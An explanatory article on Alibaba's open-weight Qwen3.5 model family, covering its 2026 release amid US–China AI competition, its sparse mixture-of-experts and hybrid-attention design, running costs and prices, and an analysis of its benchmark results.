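# Qwen3.5 and the US–China competition in open-weight frontier models

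## The February 2026 release and its setting

Qwen3.5 is a family of AI models from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company. Alibaba released the first and largest member, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on 16 February 2026, the eve of the Lunar New Year. The model takes in text, images and video and answers in text. Anyone may download it, run it on their own machines and modify it for free. According to Alibaba's own test results, it performed nearly as well as the best US models of the time, which were available only as paid online services.

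Three days before Alibaba released Qwen3.5, the Pentagon named the company on a list of firms that aid China's military, then withdrew the list. It named Alibaba again in June. By February, the leading US developers were keeping their best models on their own servers, while several leading Chinese developers were publishing theirs for download. Alibaba has since released newer generations of Qwen, but the February release is still useful for examining how far Chinese models trail American ones and what Chinese companies gain by giving models away.

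### Weights, and what it means to open them

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of one, and companies that sell access to a model usually charge by the token. The model calculates its output using parameters, numbers that are adjusted repeatedly during training to improve the results. Most parameters are weights, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network, but "the weights" ordinarily means the whole file of learned numbers. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.5*, gives the size of the download as 807 gigabytes, or roughly two bytes per parameter. "A17B" refers to the 17 billion "active" parameters that the model uses for any one token.

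An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download. This is the common definition, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private. Users send in text and get text back through what *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls "a hidden procedure", which may involve more than one model and further processing before and after. The same paper sets a stricter test for openness, which requires the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the model's architecture, and enough code to run it on any input. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B appears to pass this test too, since Alibaba published the configuration files and layer dimensions along with the weights, and several free programs can run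 the model.

The difference matters because a company with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model without sending any data to the model's developer. It can also train the model further on its own documents or remove behaviour it dislikes, including refusals the developer added for safety. A developer who regrets a release can take down the download page but cannot retrieve copies already downloaded.

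Qwen3.5 is an open-weight model. "Open source" is a more demanding label, which people often apply to models that don't meet it. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for a model whose developer releases the essential components, such as weights, source code, training data and documentation, on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. Experts still disagree, they add, about which components must be included. Alibaba headed its press release "Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen3.5", but Alibaba (2026) described the training data only in general terms, as trillions of tokens of multilingual text, images, video, scientific material and reasoning data. Nobody outside the company could rebuild the model from that description. The same was true of earlier Qwen models. The OSAI Index entry *QwQ-32B* credits Alibaba with publishing the weights of that March 2025 model under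 a standard open licence, but lists its pretraining data as "not specified or documented".

Qwen3.5 has a highly permissive licence, though Alibaba did not name it in the press release. The Decoder's article *Alibaba's free Qwen3.5 ...* identifies it as Apache 2.0, and the research firm SemiAnalysis points to the licence file in the model's repository on Hugging Face, the website where most developers download open models. Apache 2.0 is a long-established third-party software licence. It permits commercial use and modification regardless of a user's size or revenue, and mainly requires people who pass the work on to include the licence text and notices.

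Developers advertise models by comparing their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. The frontier is the group of most capable models released by a given date, so an unchanged model can be near it one month and well behind it a few months later. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision; *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents as examples. According to the Reuters report in RTHK's *Alibaba looks to beat benchmarks with Qwen push* (2026), Alibaba presented Qwen3.5 as a model for "the agentic AI era" that could operate phone and desktop applications on its own.

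### One model under two names

Alibaba caused some confusion about what it had released. In its press release, it described Qwen3.5-397B-A17B as "also named" Qwen3.5-Plus, and Caixin's *Alibaba Unveils Qwen3.5-Plus, Undercutting Gemini 3 Pro on Cost* (2026) accordingly reported that Alibaba had open-sourced Qwen3.5-Plus. In the technical post *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud used that name only for a service on its platform. Willison took the announcement to cover two models, "one open weights, one proprietary".

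Qwen3.5-Plus is "the hosted version corresponding to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B", according to the model card, the technical description that accompanies the weights, from Qwen, the Alibaba team that builds the models. The hosted version has a longer context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It handles a million tokens by default, while the downloadable model handles 262,144 and can be configured to handle about a million. The service also includes built-in tools, and the model chooses when to use them. Junyang Lin, then a leading researcher on the Qwen team, gave the same account in a remark that Willison quotes, saying that Plus adds the longer context, web search and a code interpreter, which lets the model run the programs it writes.

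The same underlying model can be downloaded or used through Alibaba's hosted service, but outsiders can inspect only the download. Users have to take Alibaba's word that the service runs the same weights unchanged. The research group Epoch AI lists the hosted version separately in its database, as *Qwen 3.5 Plus (hosted 397B-A17B)*, with the same release date and the label "closed weights".

The distinction between the hosted service and the open weights affects how to read almost any claim about Qwen3.5. The per-token prices in that week's news reports were for the hosted service. A test score obtained through Plus with its search tool on may not carry over to the weights alone. The worry that Alibaba could read what users type applies to Plus, but not to a copy running on a user's own hardware with no connection to the company.

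### From Llama to DeepSeek

Open-weight models were at first largely American. Meta's Llama was the usual choice in 2023 and 2024. Meta offered the first version to researchers in February 2023 and opened Llama 2 to commercial use that July, under its own licence, which required the very largest technology companies to ask permission. Alibaba's first Qwen models, whose weights it published in the second half of 2023, followed Llama's architecture.

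Llama 3.1, released in July 2024 with up to 405 billion parameters, was the high point of this period. In *Latest open artifacts (#19)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) call GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the most popular American open-weight model since Llama 3.1, which would place it ahead of Meta's Llama 4.

Meanwhile, a Chinese company had taken the lead. DeepSeek, a small firm in Hangzhou, released R1 in January 2025 and published its weights. R1 was a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, and its scores in mathematics and programming were close to those of OpenAI's best generally available reasoning model. RTHK describes DeepSeek as the first Chinese AI firm to break through globally and notes that technology shares then fell worldwide.

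Alibaba responded within days with Qwen2.5-Max, which it said was better than one of DeepSeek's leading models, but it did not release the weights. Its policy on openness remained mixed. In April 2025 it released the whole Qwen3 family under Apache 2.0, whereas some of its largest earlier open models had a more restrictive licence. In September it launched Qwen3-Max, with more than a trillion parameters, as a closed model. Qwen3.5 continued this pattern. Alibaba said the new open model matched Qwen3-Max at well under half the size. By its own account, then, it was giving away in February roughly the capability it had sold exclusively five months earlier. Caixin reported that a more powerful Qwen3.5-Max would follow.

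DeepSeek's lead was less secure by then. Brand and Lambert, who compare each model's downloads with those of others its size, found that DeepSeek V3.2 and the firm's other recent large models had done far worse by that measure than its releases of early 2025. Several Chinese companies could plausibly claim the top place, and all of them did so at the start of 2026.

### The weeks before the Lunar New Year

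In the weeks before the Lunar New Year on 17 February, nearly every leading Chinese developer except DeepSeek rushed out a flagship model, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026). The newsletter attributes the rush to a rumour that DeepSeek would launch V4 before the holiday, because nobody wanted to announce a model the week after V4. DeepSeek did not release V4 by then.

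An AI-generated timeline attached to the Caixin report lists model releases and updates by four other companies in the three weeks before Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January. The model has about a trillion parameters and can split a job among up to a hundred copies working in parallel. Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai, followed on 12 February with GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model it built mainly for long software tasks. MiniMax released M2.5 the next day and promoted it for programming and office documents. All three models were open-weight. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, updated its Doubao models on 14 February, two days before Alibaba's release.

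Recode China AI called GLM-5 the strongest open-weight model and Qwen3.5 the most ambitious, chiefly because Alibaba had trained it on text and images together from the beginning. Earlier Qwen generations handled images in a separate line of models, and a year earlier most leading open-weight models could read only text. Kimi K2.5 had made the same change three weeks before Qwen3.5.

Alibaba was also competing for customers in China, where its main rival was another Chinese company's chatbot, Doubao. RTHK reports that Doubao, the most widely used chatbot in the country, was approaching 200 million users, and that Alibaba had just increased the active users of its own Qwen app sevenfold by giving away food and drink coupons. A model that was cheaper to run would help Alibaba in China even if no one abroad downloaded it.

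Alibaba compared Qwen3.5 with three closed American models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. RTHK says the benchmarks in the announcement showed only wins for Qwen3.5 against these three and an older Qwen. Alibaba Cloud's much longer table is less selective. It includes a Chinese competitor, Kimi K2.5, and shows at least one of the American models ahead on many rows.

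Alibaba compared Qwen3.5 with American models that were two to three months old. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 followed within a week, and GPT-5.2 came out in December. Recode China AI lists newer models from the same three companies, GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the releases of the same few weeks as Qwen3.5. Alibaba's published figures, if accurate, therefore place Qwen3.5 near the frontier of late 2025 rather than that of February 2026.

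### The smaller models

Alibaba kept its promise to release more open models within weeks. Qwen's release log lists seven more by 2 March, which brought the family to eight.

| Released (2026) | Model | Parameters | Active for each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion |
| 24 February | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 122 billion | 10 billion |
| 24 February | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion |
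| 24 February | Qwen3.5-27B | 27 billion | all |
| 2 March | Qwen3.5-9B, 4B, 2B and 0.8B | 9, 4, 2 and 0.8 billion | all |

In March 2026 Qwen (2026) stated that all its open-weight models carried the Apache 2.0 licence. The small models may matter more in practice than the large one that made the news. Few organisations can run that 807-gigabyte model, but the smallest ones fit on an ordinary laptop, and a student or a start-up can afford to retrain them. Brand and Lambert, who tried the new models for several days, thought them a clear improvement on the previous generation but complained that the small ones still tended to "overthink", or reason at needless length.

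### What the release left open

On the day Qwen3.5 was released, nearly all the evidence about its quality came from Alibaba. Independent testers would need to get similar results, especially on tasks its developers could not have seen in advance, to confirm how close the model was to the frontier.

It was also unclear who would use Qwen3.5. People can download a free model without signing a contract or telling Alibaba what they will use it for, so there are no sales figures to consult, and even a large number of downloads may lead to little serious work. The Pentagon's short-lived list suggested that US officials saw Alibaba as a security risk, which gave American companies that buy its services reason to take notice. It was much less clear how that suspicion could affect a company that had already copied the weights to its own servers.

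## How Qwen3.5 works and what it costs to run

Alibaba designed Qwen3.5 to be cheap to run for its size. The model card and configuration file list the number and type of its layers. Alibaba Cloud's technical post adds some detail on training and speed, most of which outsiders cannot verify.

Qwen3.5 turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers and passes that list through 60 layers, which gradually change it until the model can use it to choose the next token. Each layer first brings in information from earlier tokens, such as which noun a pronoun refers to, and then processes each token separately. Qwen3.5 reduces the computation needed at both stages.

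### Experts and the router

In an ordinary, or "dense", model, the second stage is one large sub-network that processes every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. *Millie 2* (2026), a paper on running a later Qwen model on phones, explains that a small learned component, which engineers call a gate or router, selects the experts for each token and weights their contributions.

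According to Qwen's model card, each layer of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 512 experts. For each token, a router scores them all, and the ten with the highest scores process the token. An additional "shared" expert processes every token. The layer then adds up the results, giving more weight to the experts that scored higher. Each layer has its own router and experts, so two tokens sent to the same experts in one layer may go to different experts in the next.

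Nearly all of Qwen3.5's parameters are in its experts. According to the published dimensions, each expert consists of three tables of 4,096 by 1,024 numbers, or about 12.6 million parameters. With 512 experts in each of 60 layers, that adds up to about 387 billion of the model's 397 billion parameters. The 11 experts that a token uses in each layer add up to only 8.3 billion parameters over the 60 layers. Most of the other active parameters are in the attention layers, which every token passes through. In total, each token uses 17 billion parameters, or 4.3% of the model.

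Other large open-weight models of the time had the same kind of design. The table uses figures from *Qwen3.5-397B-A17B* by Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests and compares AI models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion | 17 billion | 4.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
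| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9.4% |

Alibaba first tried such a sparse design in Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model it released in September 2025. The earlier Qwen3 used eight of the 128 experts in each layer. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3-Next* reported that adding experts while keeping the number in use constant steadily reduced training error, as long as the router spread the work evenly among them.

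### Two kinds of attention

The first stage of each layer is called attention. In ordinary attention, the model calculates three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then averages their values, giving more weight to the closest matches. The model therefore has to keep the keys and values of the whole text in memory, in a store called the KV cache that grows with every token. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples it.

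Most of Qwen3.5's layers use a cheaper method, Gated DeltaNet, which Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) introduced in *Gated Delta Networks*. It replaces the growing store with a table of fixed size, called the state, and updates the table after each token. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2026), who work on the Qwen team, write the calculation as follows in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (slightly condensed here):

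eₜ = vₜ − (αₜSₜ₋₁)ᵀkₜ

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜeₜᵀ

yₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

Here Sₜ₋₁ is the state before token t, and Sₜ is the state after it. The token's key, value and query are kₜ, vₜ and qₜ. The decay αₜ and the write strength βₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the model calculates from the token. The error is eₜ, and the output is yₜ. The superscript T swaps rows and columns.

The first line fades the old state by αₜ, looks up the value stored under the new key, and subtracts that from the new value. The second line writes the difference back into the state, scaled by βₜ. The third reads the state using the query. Because every key has length one, looking up kₜ right after the update returns (1 − βₜ) times the old, faded value plus βₜ times the new one. If a text puts a meeting on Tuesday and later moves it to Thursday, a βₜ close to 1 lets the layer replace Tuesday with Thursday and leave unrelated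 entries almost unchanged.

Yang and colleagues combined two earlier methods, Mamba2 and DeltaNet. Mamba2 can only fade the whole state, so it cannot forget one fact without weakening all the others equally. DeltaNet can replace a single entry but cannot clear the state quickly when the subject changes. In the combined rule, an αₜ near 0 clears the state and an αₜ near 1 preserves it.

However, a table of fixed size can hold only a limited amount. Qwen3.5's keys are 128 numbers long, so each state can hold at most 128 fully separate keys, and further entries start to interfere with one another. Yang and colleagues tested a 1.3-billion-parameter model that used only Gated DeltaNet by hiding a number in a long text and asking for it. The model found the number 99.8% of the time in texts of about 2,000 tokens, but only 29.6% of the time at about 8,000.

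Qwen3.5 therefore keeps ordinary attention in a quarter of its layers. The model card describes 15 identical groups of four layers, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one ordinary attention layer. In total, the model has 45 Gated DeltaNet layers, which need less compute, and 15 ordinary attention layers, which can look up any earlier token exactly.

The best public evidence for this mixture came six months after the release. Qiu and colleagues trained three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model based on the Qwen3.5 architecture, each on the same amount of text. The version with the 3:1 mixture averaged 53.8% over nine benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for ordinary attention throughout and 51.2% for a version that replaced Gated DeltaNet with attention to only the nearest 128 tokens. The mixture beat ordinary attention on eight of the nine. These were small models with short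 training runs, and the team warns that the results do not show which component caused each improvement.

There had been reason to doubt that the approach would work at full size. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running AI models cheaply, found Qwen3-Next uncompetitive and noted that Alibaba had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. But the newsletter considered Qwen3.5 proof that Gated DeltaNet scales. Other Chinese developers made different choices. According to the Hugging Face community article *Qwen3.5: Nobody Agrees on Attention Anymore* (2026), Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 used a method from DeepSeek that compresses keys and values, while MiniMax kept full attention in M2.5 because the company considered it more reliable.

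### How Alibaba trained the model

Qwen3.5 was trained jointly on text, images and video, an approach called early fusion. A vision encoder turns images into lists of numbers that the model processes in the same sequence as text tokens. VentureBeat contrasts this with Alibaba's earlier practice of building a language model first and attaching the encoder afterwards. Mixing images and text can slow training because they put different loads on the hardware. Alibaba Cloud reports that it divided the work separately for the encoder and the language model, and trained nearly as fast as with text alone.

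Qwen3.5 was also trained to predict several tokens ahead. An extra module can draft the next few tokens and the main model can check them all in one pass, which takes much less time than producing them one by one. If a drafted token is wrong, the main model discards the rest of the draft and continues from there. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, supported this feature in Qwen3-Next from that model's release (vLLM, 2025).

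Most of the training calculations used 8-bit numbers, which take up half the memory of the usual 16-bit numbers. Alibaba kept 16-bit numbers in the layers most sensitive to rounding errors. According to Alibaba Cloud, this mix roughly halved the memory needed for intermediate results and made training more than 10% faster.

The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Alibaba attributes most of the improvement over Qwen3 at this stage to using "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". An environment is a setting where the model can act, such as a simulated website or a folder of code. VentureBeat reports 15,000 distinct environments. The model card's phrase "million-agent environments" probably refers to how many attempts the system can handle at once.

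Long tasks make this kind of training slow because some attempts finish much earlier than others. Alibaba let one group of machines generate attempts while another updated the parameters, and limited how far out of date the first group's copy of the model could become. It reports that this and related measures made training three to five times faster, but gives no baseline. It also has not published the training tasks, so outsiders cannot tell how closely they resemble the benchmarks it used to test the model.

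### Memory and hardware

At two bytes each, 397 billion parameters take up about 794 gigabytes, 13 gigabytes less than the 807-gigabyte download. The difference is about the size of one more layer of experts and may be the module that drafts tokens.

A fast service has to keep all of this in memory because the router may select any expert next, so the sparse design reduces computation but not the memory needed. ApX, a website with a hardware calculator, lists eight Nvidia H200 GPUs as the minimum for the uncompressed model. GPUs are the chips on which most AI models run, and each H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory. Qwen's own example commands also split the model across eight GPUs.

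Compressed copies need less memory. Willison mentions a set ranging from 94.2 to 462 gigabytes, though the smallest stores each parameter in about one bit, which reduces accuracy. VentureBeat says a compressed copy needs about 256 gigabytes of memory and recommends 512.

The text the model is processing also takes up memory, but the attention design greatly reduces how much, because only the 15 ordinary attention layers keep a KV cache. Based on the dimensions on the model card, each token adds 1,024 numbers to the cache in each of those layers, or about 31 kilobytes across all 15 at two bytes per number. A full context of 262,144 tokens needs about 8 gigabytes per user. ApX's calculator gives a figure four times as high because it counts all 60 layers. The states of the 45 Gated DeltaNet layers add about 47 million numbers, or 94 megabytes at the same precision, regardless of the length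 of the text.

For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or 34 billion operations, plus some for comparing tokens. A dense model of the same total size would need 794 billion. But arithmetic seldom limits a model while it is writing. Qiu and colleagues identify memory traffic, the movement of weights and stored text between memory and processor, as the main limit at that stage. A smaller cache reduces this traffic and lets the same machine serve more users.

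### What the speed claims compare

Alibaba Cloud compared Qwen3.5's throughput with that of two of its own earlier models. Throughput is the total number of tokens a system produces per second for all users, so a 19-fold increase would not make text appear 19 times faster for any single user.

| Qwen3.5's throughput compared with | At 32,000 tokens of context | At 256,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
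| Qwen3-Max (closed, over a trillion parameters) | 8.6 times | 19 times |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (open-weight) | 3.5 times | 7.2 times |

Nobody outside Alibaba can repeat the comparison with Qwen3-Max, because its weights are private. The comparison with Qwen3-235B-A22B is easier to check and more informative. That model has 22 billion active parameters, only 1.3 times as many as Qwen3.5, so most of the gain must come from something other than having fewer active parameters. Qwen3.5's advantage also doubles as the context grows, as one would expect from a model that stores less for each token.

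The "60% cheaper" claim about Qwen3.5 may never have described a price. RTHK, carrying a Reuters report, wrote that the model was 60% cheaper to use than its "immediate predecessor" and eight times better at processing large workloads. But Longport's *Alibaba releases Qianwen 3.5, performance comparable to Gemini 3* gives the 60% as a reduction in the memory needed for deployment, and mentions Qwen3-Max in the same passage. Both numbers probably compare Qwen3.5 with Qwen3-Max, because a model with 397 billion parameters is about 60% smaller than one with a trillion, and "eight times" is close to the 8.6 in Alibaba's own comparison.

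Software can matter as much as the model's design. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* (2026) measured how many tokens per second each AMD chip produced while users received 40 per second each. Output per chip rose from 192 tokens per second four days after the release to 3,660 in mid-May. The model and the type of chip stayed the same, and the gain came from better code and from dividing the model among two or four chips instead of the eight used in the first test. Speeds measured in the week of a release are therefore a poor guide to how fast the model can run on well-tuned software.

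### Prices

Artificial Analysis lists Alibaba's February prices as $0.60 per million input tokens and $3.60 per million output tokens. Qwen3.5 used about 86 million output tokens on Artificial Analysis's benchmarks, about 80 million of them for reasoning. The output alone comes to about $310. Qwen3-235B-A22B used 63 million tokens on the same tests, so Qwen3.5's higher token use offset part of any saving per token. Kimi K2.5 used 89 million and GLM-5 used 110 million.

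The three closed American models that Alibaba compared with Qwen3.5 cost considerably more at their developers' standard list prices. The last column shows the cost of 86 million output tokens at each price. The cost of an actual test run would differ because each model generates a different number of tokens.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 86 million output tokens |
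|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | $0.60 | $3.60 | $310 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $2.00 | $12.00 | $1,032 |
| GPT-5.2 | $1.75 | $14.00 | $1,204 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $2,150 |

On these figures, Qwen3.5 cost a little under a third as much as Gemini 3 Pro and about a seventh as much as Claude Opus 4.5 for output. VentureBeat and other outlets reported a much larger gap, saying Qwen3.5 cost one eighteenth as much as Gemini 3 Pro. Noqta, a technology website, says that claim is based on a Qwen3.5 price of $0.12 per million tokens. Eighteen times $0.12 is $2.16, close to Google's input price, so the claim appears to compare only input prices. The $0.12 is also one fifth of the $0.60 that Artificial Analysis found, and may be what Alibaba charges inside China.

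Prices per token are also an imperfect measure, because models cut text into tokens differently. Qwen3.5 has a vocabulary of about 250,000 tokens, up from 150,000, so it can often represent the same sentence with fewer tokens. Alibaba Cloud puts the gain at 10% to 60% for most languages. Alibaba's list price may also be more or less than what the service costs to run.

### Efficient design and limited chips

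US export controls restrict the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and the design of Qwen3.5 would suit a company short of them. The model needs little arithmetic per token, uses little memory for each user and is trained mostly with 8-bit numbers. Such a design can greatly reduce the computing needed for training. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3-Next took 9.3% as much computing to train as Qwen3-32B, a dense model, and performed better, although part of the saving came from using less than half as much training text.

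This is weak evidence that a chip shortage drove the design. Every company that sells access to a model wants to serve more users per chip. Alibaba presented efficiency as a benefit to customers, who could deploy the model "without proportionally increasing compute budgets". The methods are not specific to China either. In the Gated DeltaNet paper, Yang and Kautz are affiliated with MIT and Nvidia. And a sparse model still needs a lot of memory, which is expensive on AI chips.

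Alibaba has not published the total computing power it used to train Qwen3.5, and that total also can't be worked out from efficiency per token alone. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For Qwen3.5, that is about 10²⁴ operations for every ten trillion tokens. Alibaba Cloud says only that its 8-bit system scales to "tens of trillions of tokens". If Alibaba used 36 trillion, as it did for Qwen3, the total would be about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, before counting reinforcement learning and failed experiments. The real number could be well above or below this, and even an exact total would not be enough to work out how many chips Alibaba owns or which ones it used.

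Alibaba has continued in the same direction with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 6 billion active parameters that Qiu and colleagues described in August 2026. Before reinforcement learning and other later training, it beat an earlier Qwen model with the same parameter counts as Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on eight of 14 benchmarks and trailed by at most 2.6 points on the rest. It used about a ninth as much training computation as the earlier model. That model is listed as Qwen3.7-Plus in the paper's results table, so the comparison may not apply exactly to the February release of Qwen3.5.

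In February Alibaba Cloud promised more results in an "upcoming technical report". SemiAnalysis notes that Alibaba has not published a formal report for Qwen3.5, and the November paper *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) still cites the February blog post, although it cites a full report for Qwen3. Han, Yang and colleagues (2026) did publish a report in April on a related model, Qwen3.5-Omni. In August, Qiu and colleagues disclosed some of the missing details about Qwen3.5, including parts of its training recipe, but they gave the cost of training the larger model only as a ratio.

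## Tests of Qwen3.5 by Alibaba and by others

When Alibaba released Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, it published the model's scores on 84 benchmarks, 40 under the heading "Language" and 44 that use images or video. The tables also give scores for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, although the image and video table has gaps. Most scores are the percentage of tasks a model got right.

### Alibaba's own results

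Qwen3.5 beat all three American models on five of the 40 language benchmarks in Alibaba Cloud's table. Two of these, IFBench and MultiChallenge, test whether a model follows detailed instructions. A third, BrowseComp, tests whether it can find obscure facts online. The fourth was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, in the version that allows tools such as web search. The fifth was NOVA-63, a multilingual test.

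Qwen3.5 scored below all three American models on 11 of the 40 language benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam without tools, two sets of competition mathematics problems and a test of work in a computer terminal. On another 24, it beat at least one of the three and lost to at least one. By Alibaba's own figures, each of the three was ahead of Qwen3.5 on most of the benchmarks. Qwen3.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro on 17, GPT-5.2 on 15 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 13.

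Qwen3.5 did much better with images and video. All three American models have scores on 34 of those 44 benchmarks. Qwen3.5 led on 17 of the 34, tied with Gemini 3 Pro on one, and came last on only one, a test of video understanding. Its leads over the best American model were small, at most 3.2 points, except on V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures. Gemini 3 Pro was usually the strongest American model in this table, and Qwen3.5 beat it on 23 of the 39 benchmarks where both have scores.

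| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Qwen3.5 | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 76.4 | 80.0 | 80.9 | 76.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Complete jobs by typing commands in a terminal | 52.5 | 54.0 | 59.3 | 54.2 |
| GPQA | Answer graduate-level science questions | 88.4 | 92.4 | 87.0 | 91.9 |
| AIME 2026 | Solve problems from a US high-school mathematics contest | 91.3 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
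| OSWorld-Verified | Operate programs on a desktop computer | 62.2 | 38.2 | 66.3 | not given |
| IFBench | Obey precise instructions about the answer | 76.5 | 75.4 | 58.0 | 70.4 |
| MathVision | Solve contest problems that include diagrams | 88.6 | 83.0 | 74.3 | 86.6 |

On the first five of these, Qwen3.5 scored four to seven points below the best American model. Gaps of this size can represent very few questions. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the 5.4-point gap between Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.2 is fewer than two problems.

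Alibaba also tested the base model, the version not yet trained to follow instructions and reason at length. It led on 17 of 18 benchmarks and tied on the other, but Alibaba compared it only with earlier-generation base models from Chinese developers, such as GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the base versions of their leading models, so these scores do not measure how far Qwen3.5 was from the frontier.

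### How test settings change the scores

A model's benchmark score depends on its weights, and also on which tools it can use, how long it can reason and the software around it. Alibaba's footnotes contain several examples.

On BrowseComp, a model reads many web pages, and their text gradually fills its context window. Alibaba tested Qwen3.5 with two methods of freeing space. Qwen3.5 scored 69.0 when the software removed the older text returned by tools once that text reached a set length. It scored 78.6 with "discard-all", which clears the whole record of earlier tool use when it grows too long and lets the model carry on. The 9.6-point difference is eight times Qwen3.5's lead over Claude Opus 4.5 under the first method, since Claude scored 67.8. Alibaba did not state which method, if any, the American models used. The fairest comparison is with Kimi K2.5, which scored 74.9, also with discard-all.

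Qwen3.5 beat Gemini 3 Pro on BabyVision, a set of simple visual puzzles, only when it could write and run short programs. It scored 52.3 with this tool and 43.3 without it, compared with 49.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. Without the tool, Qwen3.5's wins on image and video tests therefore fall from 17 to 16. On V*, the tool raised Qwen3.5's score from 91.1 to 95.8, but Qwen3.5 was ahead either way.

The effect is even larger on Humanity's Last Exam. Qwen3.5 scored 28.7 without tools, the lowest of the four models, and 48.3 with them, the highest. It gained 19.6 points, compared with 12.6 for Claude Opus 4.5, 10.0 for GPT-5.2 and 8.3 for Gemini 3 Pro. The published figures are consistent with two explanations: Qwen3.5 could be unusually good at looking things up, or Alibaba could have built a better search setup for its own model than for the others.

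Some of Alibaba's choices helped its competitors. On MathVision, it ran Qwen3.5 with one fixed prompt but reported the better of two results for every other model. On TAU2-Bench, which simulates customer service, it corrected the airline tasks for all models, using fixes from Anthropic's documentation.

Developers also differ in which tasks they count. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes that OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Epoch AI itself used 484. Testers usually omit tasks because they do not run reliably on their machines. If a model solved 80% of 477 tasks and would have failed the other 23, its score on all 500 would be about 76%. This worst-case difference is as large as the gap between GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 on this benchmark.

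Alibaba's published scores for the same model can differ between documents. Alibaba Cloud lists Qwen3-VL, the older vision model, at 54.7 on the medical image test SLAKE and 41.2 on another, PMC-VQA. Qwen's model card lists it at 72.5 and 56.1. Qwen3.5's scores are the same in both documents, so its improvement over Qwen3-VL on SLAKE is 25 points by Alibaba Cloud's figures and seven by the model card's.

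### Independent tests

Artificial Analysis published its results on 17 February, one day after the release. Qwen3.5 scored 45 on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. That put it third among open-weight models, behind GLM-5 with 50 and Kimi K2.5 with 47. In Alibaba's table, however, Qwen3.5 beats Kimi K2.5 on 26 of the 38 language benchmarks where both have scores.

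Qwen3.5 scored well above the previous generation's Qwen3-235B-A22B, whose July 2025 version had scored 29. Artificial Analysis found the biggest improvements in work as an agent and in following instructions, where the IFBench score rose by 28 percentage points. On GDPval-AA, which compares models' work on office tasks such as preparing presentations, Qwen3.5 was rated 1,221 and the older model 860. Under the Elo system, which is also used in chess, this difference of 361 points means that Qwen3.5 should produce the better work in about 89% of direct comparisons.

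Artificial Analysis also found that Qwen3.5 had a hallucination rate of 88%. The company defines this rate as how often a model answers a question when it should have refused or admitted that it did not know. Qwen3.5 answered 30% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of the other 70%, or about 62% of all questions, and declined to answer the remaining 8% or so.

The company subtracts the wrong answers from the right ones to get an overall score, which was −32 for Qwen3.5, compared with −11 for Kimi K2.5 and −1 for GLM-5. The older Qwen scored −48. Nearly all of the improvement came from more correct answers, since the hallucination rate, which was 90% for the older model, had barely changed. For factual questions without a search tool, these scores were a good reason to prefer Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5 to Qwen3.5.

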